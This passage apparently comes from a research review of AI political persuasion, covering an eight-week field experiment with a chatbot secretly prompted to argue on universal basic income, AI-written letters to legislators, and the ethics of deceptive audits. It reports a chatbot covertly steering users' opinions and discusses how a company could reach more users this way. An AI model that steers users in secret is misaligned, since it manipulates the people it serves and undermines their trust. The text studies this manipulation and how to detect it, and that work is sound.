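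The dropouts are informative, however. Nearly a third of the people who had passed two attention checks didn't open everything, even though the researchers had paid them to read.

### Guaranteed exposure and attention

Survey experiments mostly avoid the problem of getting people's attention, because the researchers choose the topic, show participants the message or chatbot, and pay them for their time. This is the right way to measure how persuasive a message is once someone attends to it, but it doesn't measure how often people would attend to it in ordinary use.

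Participants in the British study of 707 issues could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But they had already sat down to do a paid task, with fewer distractions than usual. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say that perhaps the most important limit on their results is that it is unclear whether people would sustain demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters also hear many competing messages and can avoid the ones they dislike. In the published reviews of the election experiments, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee similarly warned that distraction, cynicism and reluctance might lower persuasion in a real campaign.

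Participants in survey experiments don't always know that somebody is trying to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the election experiments, says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, Lin and colleagues told participants in the American experiment that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral. They revealed the AI's instructions only in the debriefing. So consenting participants can also be deceived about a chatbot's aim. Whether the message reaches them depends only on their agreeing to the conversation.

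### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, reports the experiment whose hidden prompts on a universal basic income served earlier as an example of prompt design. A universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation.

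They built a chatbot service with the usual features, including web search, file uploads and voice, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those who did used the service for four weeks, partly on set tasks such as planning a trip, so that it would become familiar. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

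- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a basic income. (It took a side at random for those who were neutral.)
- Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they talked to a second chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to bring up a basic income at most once in a conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where the subject came up naturally.

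After eight weeks, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued, compared with everyone who had used the ordinary version. The 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069. The researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which gives a *p*-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up.

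The single overt conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.41. On a five-point scale, the hidden persuasion moved people 0.05 points and the overt conversation 0.49. These effects equal about 1 point and 12 points on a 100-point scale, so the overt conversation worked about as well as those in the large British study. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

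This comparison is much stronger than one between one team's survey and another team's field experiment, because the issue, the questions and the pool of voters were the same, and voters were randomly assigned to each kind of persuasion.

### How much of the gap comes from exposure

One explanation is that participants rarely saw the hidden message. The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to see it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen the chatbot mention a basic income at least once.

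The chatbot did not always argue for the intended side when it mentioned the topic. When it was supposed to argue against a basic income, for example, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. The researchers therefore also measured the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among those who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points.

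The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it averages in the people who never met the argument. Dividing it by the share whom the argument reached gives the complier average causal effect:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

If hidden persuasion had a smaller effect only because its argument reached fewer people, the effect on those reached would be close to the overt conversation's 0.36. It is about a fifth of that, and even the top of its interval, 0.14, is less than half. The tenfold gap between hidden and overt persuasion is therefore roughly a factor of two from lower exposure multiplied by a factor of five from a smaller effect on those reached.

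The division assumes, first, that the instruction didn't prevent anyone from seeing the argument who would otherwise have seen it. This seems safe, since fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary chatbot saw it. Second, it assumes that the instruction changed views only through conversations that count as arguing the assigned side. If half-hearted mentions also had some effect, 0.07 is slightly too high. Dividing by the 60% who saw any mention gives 0.06, so the conclusion hardly depends on which conversations are counted.

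Opportunities to mention a basic income may not have been rare, though. Over the eight weeks, a classifier identified about 18 conversations per person in which the user wrote something that could have led the chatbot to mention one, but the chatbot did so in only 11% of them. Exposure was therefore low in large part because the chatbot left most of these opportunities unused, and a company less concerned about discretion could have reached more people more often.

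### Why the argument was weaker when it did arrive

People exposed to the hidden argument probably read only about 150 words on basic income over eight weeks, scattered through answers about other things. On average, they had fewer than three conversations in which the chatbot raised the subject. In such conversations, the sentences that named a basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

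Earlier results suggest why an aside might have so little effect. In the British study, the model was most persuasive when prompted to supply facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With that prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, while an aside of one or two sentences has room for perhaps two or three.

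Velez and colleagues also tested whether people with more exposure moved more. Those whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but the researchers found no difference in how far the two groups' views moved. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because the experiment could not have detected the difference we would expect. If every persuasive conversation had contributed equally to the effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 more than the second, and the margin of error on that difference is about 0.09.

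Timing made the comparison less even, because participants answered the questions minutes after the overt conversation, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old. Among the quarter of respondents whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. The researchers warn against reading this as a causal estimate, because these people used the chatbot differently from the rest. But a larger effect soon after exposure does fit an earlier trial on the same platform. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media for a week with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to about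 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

| Kind of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, everyone with the instruction | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Hidden, those whom the argument reached | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Hidden, those reached who had an opening in the last day | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Hidden, in a paid discussion of social media | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
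| Overt, one conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

The social media trial covered a different topic and used a more forceful prompt, so the rows are not directly comparable. Still, the effect was larger wherever participants saw more of the argument and answered the questions sooner afterwards.

The researchers had planned a follow-up four weeks after the final survey, which would have shown how much of the overt effect of 0.36 lasted, but they cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. If the overt effect had faded as much in a month as the effect of GPT-4o did in the British study, about 0.14 would have remained. That would still be twice the effect on people whom the hidden argument reached, but the headline ratio of ten to one would be smaller.

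### What the users noticed

Users showed some awareness of the hidden persuasion. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, those whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade me" and 0.12 higher on seeming biased. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it, and less willing to recommend it to a friend. The differences were small, between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and each was only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

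The overt conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations. On these estimates, hiding the persuasion made it much less noticeable but also less effective by about the same proportion, so the chatbot aroused roughly as much suspicion per unit of persuasion as when it argued openly.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying to steer its users in this way would risk losing some of them. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't observe anyone leaving. The researchers paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, and participants sent about as many messages with the hidden instruction as without it. Their stated trust in the platform did not differ detectably either. The ratings do show that average users picked up on a prompt written to avoid suspicion. Outsiders could probably detect such an instruction better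 by sending a chatbot the same questions month after month and comparing the answers, as the researchers suggest.

### Reasons the field effect could be too low or too high

A determined company could presumably persuade people more than this experiment did. The chatbot's persuasive remarks were brief and rare, and the experiment changed only its prompt. In the British study, special training for persuasion raised the effect of open-source models by a further 2.3 points, though it did much less for models from the leading companies. Participants had used the service for only four weeks, whereas some people have used the same commercial chatbot for years. They also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have made them wary. Every weekly survey asked them about a basic income, and repeating an answer could make people reluctant to change it, although one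 overtly persuasive conversation still shifted their opinions.

Other features made persuasion easier than usual. People hold their views on a basic income loosely, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported versions of the idea. The payments and suggested questions led people to have more conversations, and more about the economy, than they would have had on their own. On this platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot with a slant on either topic would have had few chances to persuade users.

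The participants were also unusual, since more than 99.9% of the people invited did not enrol. They were more Democratic than voters in the three states and more likely to vote. It is hard to say whether this made the measured effect larger or smaller. The overt conversation persuaded them less than similar conversations had persuaded people in a pilot on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. In that pilot, conversations about a basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. Some of the drop in effect from survey experiments to ordinary life may therefore be due to who answers surveys rather than to the change in setting.

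A small effect per person can add up to a large one. One changed instruction could reach every user of a popular chatbot at almost no cost, and a shift of 1 percentage point would decide some elections. But the interval around that 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and the estimate comes from an issue on which people's views were easy to change.

### Choice, source and outcome

The basic income experiment measured exposure and, less precisely, dose. It only partly measured the other ways in which surveys differ from ordinary use.

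In ordinary use, people choose what to talk about. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, a month before the midterm elections. Politics and social issues more broadly accounted for nearly 6%. People who raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. Survey experiments also include people who would never have raised politics with a chatbot.

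People can also refuse to take part. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge a conversation that a campaign might offer them. They judged it more harshly if its stated aim was to persuade rather than inform, and also if the other party was a chatbot rather than a person. For example, they thought it less acceptable and trusted the organisation behind it less. But replacing the person with a chatbot made no consistent difference to their willingness to take part in either country. So people dislike the idea of AI campaigners, but this is not yet good evidence that they would refuse to talk to one.

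Labeling a message as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for little-known policies. The arguments moved support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between people told that an AI wrote them, people told that a policy expert did, and people told nothing. The results don't rule out that the AI label reduced the effect by nearly 3 points relative to the expert label. Suspicion about motives seems to reduce persuasion more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they thought it was politically biased. An assistant that someone has used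 for months might benefit from trust that a survey chatbot lacks, but it also has more trust to lose if the user starts to doubt whose interests it serves.

Experiments that measure opinions may be a poor guide to actions. In the petition experiments, the prompt that relied on facts did best at changing opinions of the petition but worst at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with nearly 24 for a prompt that combined all the techniques. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour. But they compared only 15 versions in one study and 8 in the other, so this result is weak evidence by itself. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5.

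The researchers have a convincing explanation for the difference. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already had. A survey that measures only opinions would miss the increase in signing, which may be more useful to a campaign than the change in opinions.

### Messages that arrive uninvited

The tenfold shrinkage doesn't apply to the audits of legislators or to the phishing tests, because the sender of an email decides when it arrives and what it is about. A letter about gun control reaches a legislator's office whether or not anyone there has raised the subject. The whole letter is also about that subject, whereas the hidden chatbot had only two sentences to give to its own.

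These field tests also count the people who paid no attention. A response rate based on messages sent includes every office that never opened the letter, and a click rate includes every employee who ignored the email. The field figures therefore already reflect the drop in effect between a survey and ordinary life. Francia and colleagues' participants predicted more clicks than the staff in Braunschweig made, and that difference is probably the same kind of drop.

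The phishing emails still had some artificial help, because they bypassed the universities' spam filters. An audit of replies also doesn't measure persuasion. If a 200-word message moves its readers by 7 points, as in the British study, but only a quarter of the recipients read it, the average effect across all recipients is less than 2 points, even if every one of them sends a polite reply. In the Reddit experiment, the posters had asked for counterarguments and were ready to read them, so their delta rate is a poor guide to how people who haven't asked would respond.

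Campaign texting falls between the letter and the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. A campaign can send the first message to anyone whose number it has, but the conversation continues only if the voter writes back. If one voter in ten did so and stayed long enough to be moved by 0.36 standard deviations, as in the overt conversation about a basic income, the average effect over everyone texted would be 0.036 standard deviations. That is almost exactly what eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved, for the cost of a text message and a few minutes of computing.

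The reply rate of one in ten is invented, and the people who reply would not be a random tenth. Many would probably be supporters already. That would make the texts less effective at changing minds than this calculation implies, but the petition results suggest it might make them more effective at getting people to sign, donate or turn out.

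## Consent and harm when researchers deceive officials

An unsolicited letter makes a realistic test because the recipient has not agreed to take part, but this may also give the recipient grounds for complaint. Kreps and Kriner sent letters from invented constituents to more than 7,000 state legislators, none of whom had consented to an experiment. Political scientists have long argued about whether this is acceptable, mostly in relation to audits of discrimination. Only part of the case for those audits applies to AI-written letters.

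### The case for auditing officials without consent

Gwyneth McClendon, who had run a deceptive experiment on South African politicians, made the case for deceiving officials in the newsletter of the American Political Science Association's Experimental Section (2012). She argued that representatives get email from constituents every day, so one more message is nothing unusual for them. She also argued that they would behave differently if they knew researchers were watching, and that the public has a strong interest in whether they treat people fairly.

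Representatives have a duty to answer mail from their constituents, but an invented sender is not a constituent. An unelected aide also often writes the reply. In *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness*, Campbell and Bolet (2021) describe an audit in which they sent two short emails about the Covid-19 crisis to each of the 650 British MPs in late 2020. They regarded only the MPs as subjects and collected no data about staff. Many people disagreed with this view when they learned of the audit, and Campbell and Bolet admit that they had not fully considered the caseworkers' feelings.

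McClendon also thinks that deceiving politicians is slightly less troubling than deceiving other people, because politicians routinely lie and expect others to lie to them. This seems the weakest part of her case, since someone who expects lies from opponents hasn't agreed to hear them from a university. Washington Monthly quotes Karl Kurtz, who wrote on the blog of the national association of American state legislatures that such experiments treat legislators "as lab rats" and compared the experiments to an FBI sting without the justification.

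The argument that consent would change behaviour is much stronger. An official who knows about a discrimination audit can answer everyone. Officials have less to hide in an authorship audit, but a warned aide would look for fakes, and the audit is meant to measure suspicion. The objection is that this shows only that deception is useful. APSA's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, adopted in 2020, treats likely refusal as a reason to ask for consent.

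Audits have served the public interest by influencing policy. Campbell and Bolet cite an audit for the British government in which 10.7% of job applications with white-sounding names got a positive response, compared with 6.2% of those with ethnic minority names. Then prime minister David Cameron used the result in a 2015 speech to promote hiding applicants' names during recruitment. The public has an equally real interest in knowing whether AI can fill legislators' inboxes with fake mail. But a study serves that interest only if its result answers the question, and a reply rate alone is weak evidence.

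The appeal to accountability is also much weaker when researchers vary whether a person or GPT-3 wrote the letter, instead of varying the sender's race. An office would be treating a constituent unfairly if it ignored him because of his race, as in the test with the fictitious DeShawn Jackson, but it does nothing wrong by answering a letter from GPT-3. If AI mail is a threat, the office is one of its victims. An authorship audit is therefore closer to a phishing test, for which the organisation at risk usually gives permission.

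A legislature's leaders could similarly authorise a test of its mail and tell nobody else. The other members would not have consented, and they might well object to a presiding officer from the other party arranging secret tests of their offices. But the authorisation would barely affect their behaviour, and somebody responsible for the institution would have agreed to the risk.

### Time and attention

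Nobody measured how much time the GPT-3 letters took up, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate. If someone spent one minute reading each of the 32,398 emails, the reading would have taken 540 hours. Legislators sent about 5,300 replies, and at five minutes each, writing them would have taken another 440 hours. The total of 980 hours is about half a year's work for one full-time employee, or eight minutes per legislator.

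The times needed to read and answer each email are guesses. The total is about 450 hours if reading takes half a minute and answering takes two minutes, or about 2,400 hours if they take two minutes and 15 minutes. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because spam filters probably stopped many of the emails and offices often answer with a form letter.

Some offices lost much more than eight minutes. An office that ignored five letters lost at most five minutes under the main assumptions, while an office that answered all five lost half an hour. The experiment therefore took the most time from the legislators who are most conscientious about their mail, many of whom have no staff to help with it.

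In a September 2023 column, the radio host Erickson reported that Daniel Linville, a West Virginia delegate who chairs the state House's Technology and Infrastructure Committee, told him the researchers had not responded to his inquiries. Erickson writes that Linville and others had spent time on constituents who didn't exist, and calls them "victims" of the study. The column wrongly says that AI generated all of the letters and that some were handwritten, but these errors don't affect Linville's complaint. Since the researchers asked thousands of legislators for replies, they can reasonably be expected to answer a legislator's inquiries.

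The time an MP spends on audit emails also leaves less time for real constituents. Students who had worked for MPs told Bischof, Cohen and colleagues (2021) that an MP usually receives about 100 items of correspondence a day (*Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents*). Two extra emails over the seven weeks of Campbell and Bolet's audit were therefore less than a thousandth of an MP's correspondence.

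Critics objected to the effort the audit wasted and to its timing, since it took place during a pandemic, when offices were handling urgent requests from people in trouble. The university's ethics committee had considered the burden of two emails but not when they would arrive. Campbell and Bolet now recommend a formal check of a study's burdens and benefits in light of current events. The GPT-3 experiment also ran in 2020.

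### Reputation, trust and later research

Audits compare group averages, so their results pose little risk to any one official's reputation. Individual replies are riskier. For example, the legislator who asked Rebecca Johnson about her name might be embarrassed if a reader traced the reply. APSA's principles accept some harm to officials' reputations in research on their public duties, and accept more for people who make policy than for front-line employees. Researchers running an authorship audit have little need for that allowance, because they aren't looking for misconduct that the public needs to know about.

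Researchers risk their own reputations too. Some MPs reacted to the British audit by sending insults, such as "You have brought shame on your university", to the junior team members whose accounts had sent the emails. Campbell and Bolet advise that only the lead investigator should write to officials.

Real constituents may also suffer if offices stop trusting their mail. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York told Gothamist that digital deception could lead politicians to put less time and trust in email. Audits could contribute to this, since an office that learns of one may start ignoring strangers, including constituents who had never heard of the experiment.

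Researchers could measure this harm by telling offices about an audit in random order over several months and asking real constituents whether they had received replies. The British charity mySociety already asks users of its letter-writing website whether they got a reply. According to mySociety's *Why do representatives write back?*, the share who said yes fell from 63% in 2005 to 50% in the year after the 2015 election.

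There is little evidence on whether deception damages later research. McClendon describes a laboratory experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter in which some participants wrongly believed they were bargaining with people rather than computers. The researchers revealed the deception, then invited everyone to an unrelated study three weeks later. Deceived women were slightly less likely to return, but there were few other differences.

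Besides staying away, politicians can contact universities and funders. *Using Citizen Voice to Evaluate Experiments on Politicians* (John, Kim and Soto-Tamayo 2023) reports that after the British audit, the Speaker of the House of Commons wrote to the head of King's College London and to the research council that had paid for the study. McClendon suggests that researchers run such experiments only where they expect to need officials' cooperation again, so that they bear some of the consequences of annoying them.

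### False signals of public opinion

A letter about abortion from an invented constituent misleads a legislator about what the district wants, while a question about how to register to vote, like the one Butler and Broockman sent, does not. *Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research* (Pedersen, Louwerse and Zittel, 2021) cites an article by Zittel and colleagues from the same year that lists the drawbacks of these experiments as including deception, the burden on officials, distortion of the political process and the risk of a backlash against the profession. For their own audit, which included Campbell and Bolet's British study, Pedersen and colleagues wrote emails that expressed worries about Covid-19 and asked questions but took no position.

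Kreps and Kriner's letters took positions on issues such as guns and policing. Each letter's slant was random, so the false opinions roughly cancelled out across the country, but not within every office. If the program drew the issue and the side independently for each letter, about half of the offices received at least two letters on the same side of the same issue. Two such letters would hardly be noticed in a large district with heavy mail, but in a small one they might be most of what the legislator heard about that issue that fortnight.

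Researchers could reduce this harm by choosing issues that are not before the legislature, or by waiting until the session ends. They could also write to every office soon afterwards with a list of the invented names, so aides can remove those letters from their tallies. Sending each office an equal number of letters for and against would remove the slant but take up more time.

Researchers could avoid the problem by sending requests for information instead of opinions, but such requests are too formulaic to test authorship well. Discrimination audits don't face this dilemma because researchers can vary the sender's name on any message.

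### Professional and legal rules

APSA's principles distinguish four kinds of deception:

- Identity deception is about who the researchers are or whom they work with.
- Activity deception is about what they are doing, and includes not telling people that they are in a study.
- Motivation deception is about the reasons for the research or the use of its data.
- Misinformation is false information about the world.

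The GPT-3 letters involved all four, if one follows Bischof and colleagues in counting a constituent's invented political preferences as misinformation.

The principles are non-binding guidance. They allow researchers to forgo consent in some cases, for example when the risk is minimal, the design requires deception or the subjects are powerful, but researchers should defend the decision in print. Deceptive research on powerful people may sometimes be permissible under the principles even when it does more than minimal harm.

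In a draft of APSA's principles, a committee also advised researchers who expect to burden participants to use the smallest study that will do. The adopted guidance on deception doesn't repeat this. The advice is good, but an authorship audit may still need thousands of letters, and an audit too small to answer its question wastes everybody's time.

American regulation became stricter in January 2019, when federal rules stopped exempting research on elected and appointed officials, over APSA's objections. Researchers with federal funding, or at universities that review all research on people, now have to satisfy an institutional review board, the university's ethics committee. According to APSA, these boards no longer have a regulatory basis for allowing harm to an official's reputation or employment. Brigham Young University's guide *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* explains that deceptive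 studies generally don't qualify for other exemptions unless participants know in advance that researchers will deceive them. Boards can still approve an audit of officials. Gothamist reports that Kreps and Kriner's design went through an extra review because of the deception.

In Europe, Pedersen and colleagues found no national or EU law that requires ethics review of field experiments on politicians. Universities, funding agencies and journals often demand it anyway, and they apply different standards. The team submitted the same design to a local ethics board in each of four countries:

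| Country | Level of the board | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Faculty | Approved after questions about legal issues |
| Netherlands | Faculty | Approved after questions about anonymity |
| United Kingdom | University | Refused, then approved with a debriefing and a right to withdraw |
| Denmark | University | Refused twice |

The Danish board insisted that MPs opt in after the debriefing and that the researchers process no MP's data before then. The team cancelled the Danish study because it could not even have checked how the MPs who opted in differed from the rest. European data protection law also applied, and the British board asked the team to mention it in the debriefing letter.

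Pedersen and colleagues suspect that boards are more likely to approve a study when their members work in similar fields. The only political scientist on the Danish board could not take part in the discussion. The researchers would like reviewers who know the discipline, but concede that they may be less impartial. Four boards are too few to tell whether the faculty boards were better informed or just more lenient towards colleagues.

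### What officials and voters accept

Nobody seems to have surveyed officials about covert audits. In the closest study, *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, Naurin and Öhberg asked 1,864 Swedish politicians and 3,755 other citizens about research practices in surveys. On a scale from 1 (very problematic) to 7 (completely unproblematic), politicians rated experiments within a survey 4.4 on average and citizens rated them 4.9. Naurin and Öhberg conclude that the results don't support the common belief that politicians "can take more". Both groups objected far more to researchers never reporting their results, which politicians rated 2.2 and citizens 2.4.

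These respondents had joined a research panel and were judging surveys that people choose to answer, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would accept letters from invented constituents. Politicians in their country also generally trust researchers, and less trusting politicians elsewhere may well be stricter.

In the British audit, 161 of the 650 MPs (25%) withdrew their data after learning about the study. This is probably a lower bound on the share who objected, since others may have been annoyed without bothering to answer, or may never have seen the message. A few MPs wrote to support the researchers, including one who called the study "perfectly reasonable".

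British voters are more accepting of such research. John and colleagues showed each of 8,040 adults one of seven scenarios, six of which described research on MPs. On average, respondents rated the research 5.6 out of 7 for acceptability, compared with 4.7 for a journalist posing as a constituent. Ratings did not differ significantly between studies that used invented senders, real constituents or MPs who had agreed beforehand, or between studies with and without a debriefing. About 60% of respondents said they would be glad to have their own MP in the research.

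Only 34% to 48% of the people shown each research scenario could correctly identify its features afterwards, so many may not have noticed the deception they were approving. But the conclusions were the same among those who identified the features correctly. Voters also don't have to answer the letters, as officials do. An American survey by Scott Desposato, which John and colleagues describe, found that both the public and scholars reacted negatively to every form of deception and to experiments without consent.

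Researchers who work with politicians disagree about audit studies. Vis and Stolwijk (2020) consulted 23 such researchers for *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, and some said nobody should run audit studies because they involve deception.

### Real constituents with AI drafts

The most promising alternative for authorship audits is to recruit real constituents and randomly assign each letter to be written by the constituent or drafted by AI. Because the senders hold the opinions in their letters, the letters don't mislead the office about what constituents think, and any time the office spends on them goes to people it represents. The office still doesn't know it is in a study.

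Campbell and Bolet considered using real constituents for their audit but decided against it. They would have needed 1,300 people, and would have had to ask them to pose as somebody else in order to vary ethnicity and class. An authorship audit avoids this second difficulty because the same person can send either a human-written or an AI-written letter.

Recruitment remains hard. Bischof and colleagues found pairs of constituents with opposing views by paying students £2 for every survey that someone in their network completed. The researchers opened email accounts in the participants' names, with permission, and spread the letters over a month. The final sample of 291 voters sent 624 emails to 102 MPs. Some MPs received two emails and others as many as ten, which the researchers acknowledge as a fairness problem. Detecting a 1.9-point gap at the GPT-3 experiment's response rates would take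 about 5,500 volunteers sending roughly two letters each.

The design would also show only whether AI wording makes an office less likely to answer a real person, not whether the office can spot a person who doesn't exist. Participants would have to approve their drafts and might rewrite them, which would make the AI and human letters more alike. If researchers recruited mainly through students, as Bischof and colleagues did at first, the human baseline would again be student writing.

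### Asking officials openly

Landgrave (2021), in *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, used no invented senders and concealed only the study's purpose. As Bischof and colleagues describe it, Landgrave invited state legislators to take part in a research survey in return for a donation to a scholarship fund, either for Hispanic students or for students in general. The offices discriminated against Hispanics, but less when they believed their behaviour would become public.

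Researchers could test the effect of AI authorship by sending invitations under their own names and having AI write half of them. This would cost little and deceive almost no one. But offices treat a researcher's invitation differently from a constituent's letter, so researchers would learn little about constituent mail.

Researchers could also seek advance general consent, asking legislators at the start of a term to agree to receive a few test messages at unannounced times over the next two years. Those who agreed would probably be unusually responsive, and they might stay suspicious for months. The sample would also be small. Vis and Stolwijk cite response rates of about 10% for online surveys of American state legislators. If a tenth of the 7,132 legislators agreed and each received one letter, the minimum detectable effect would be about 8 percentage points at the GPT-3 experiment's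 response rates. A legislator's consent also wouldn't cover the aide who reads the mail.

Researchers could instead pay a panel of current or former aides to work through a simulated inbox. The aides can consent for themselves, explain their decisions and each handle many letters, and no real constituent waits longer for an answer. However, the aides would be on their guard because they would know it was a test, and they would not risk offending a real voter.

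### Debriefing and compensation

Ethics boards disagree even about whether to tell officials about the deception afterwards. McClendon proposed a full debriefing for her South African experiment, but her board asked her to remove it before granting approval. American guidelines at the time cautioned that a debriefing might itself cause distress. McClendon knew of no earlier field experiment on officials that had included one. She thinks the wrong of deceiving people should weigh more than the distress of learning the truth.

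The British case shows that debriefing can harm a study. Two earlier audits of MPs caused no public controversy because nobody told the MPs about them. Campbell and Bolet call their own debriefing email "a self-detonated public exposure". Their data also suffered, because 161 of the 650 MPs used their right to withdraw. Losing a quarter of the sample raises the minimum detectable effect by about 15%. Of the 489 MPs who remained, 74% had replied in some form. The rate for all 650 could be anywhere from 56%, if none of those who withdrew had replied, to 80%, if all of them had.

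The withdrawals caused most of the statistical damage. Researchers can debrief officials without offering them the option to withdraw, but this gives officials less control. The case for debriefing seems stronger for AI letters that express opinions than for most audits, because officials who aren't told are left with a false belief about their district. A debriefing can also produce evidence, as legislators' comments after the GPT-3 experiment did.

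McClendon suggests replacing the usual one-off email with an online forum where officials can watch the researchers explain the study and question them anonymously. Campbell and Bolet wish they had included a short, plain summary of whose data they had collected and why, and had made clear that they weren't rating individual offices.

In *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, Butler and Desposato propose that researchers compensate for the time they take by donating money or time to the affected communities. Researchers would preregister the donation and publish proof of it. The requirement wouldn't weaken the evidence, because the letters and analysis would stay the same. Officials would still be deceived, but researchers would have less reason to run large studies of little value. At $30 an hour, a rate made up for illustration, the estimated 980 hours for the GPT-3 experiment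 would have cost about $29,000, or 91 cents an email. Poorer universities might not be able to afford such studies.

McClendon points out that answering mail uses public resources, so the obvious recipient of any compensation would be the public treasury. A donation to a charity compensates taxpayers only indirectly.

### Whether cheap AI text changes the balance

Bischof and colleagues see an advantage in the high cost of recruiting real constituents, because it keeps researchers from overusing a small pool of officials. AI text makes overuse easier, although writing was never the main expense of an audit (Butler and Broockman needed only six versions of one email). Sending many copies of a few texts risks discovery, but a model can write a different letter for every office. It can also keep writing to any aide who answers, which would take far more of the aide's time than a single reply.

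If ten teams a year repeated the GPT-3 experiment, they would send each legislator about 45 letters and take up 9,800 hours across all legislators. Each team could truthfully tell its ethics board that its study would take about eight minutes per legislator, and no board would see the total. A confidential register of planned audits, with a yearly limit on messages per office, would address this better than stricter review of each study.

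More audits would also make each one less reliable. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* argues that recipients are more likely to realise they are in a study when researchers pose as kinds of people who rarely contact them. A state legislator who hears from several articulate strangers in one week may also suspect a study. That suspicion would shrink the response gap, as interference between letters to one office does.

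Campaigns can already send AI-written mail in bulk, and legislators need to know how well their offices cope with it. The 2020 evidence concerns a model that nobody would choose today, so one careful audit of a current model could justify taking several minutes of each legislator's time, particularly if the legislature had authorised it. A tenth audit in the same year would take just as much of the offices' time, and they would probably learn very little from it.
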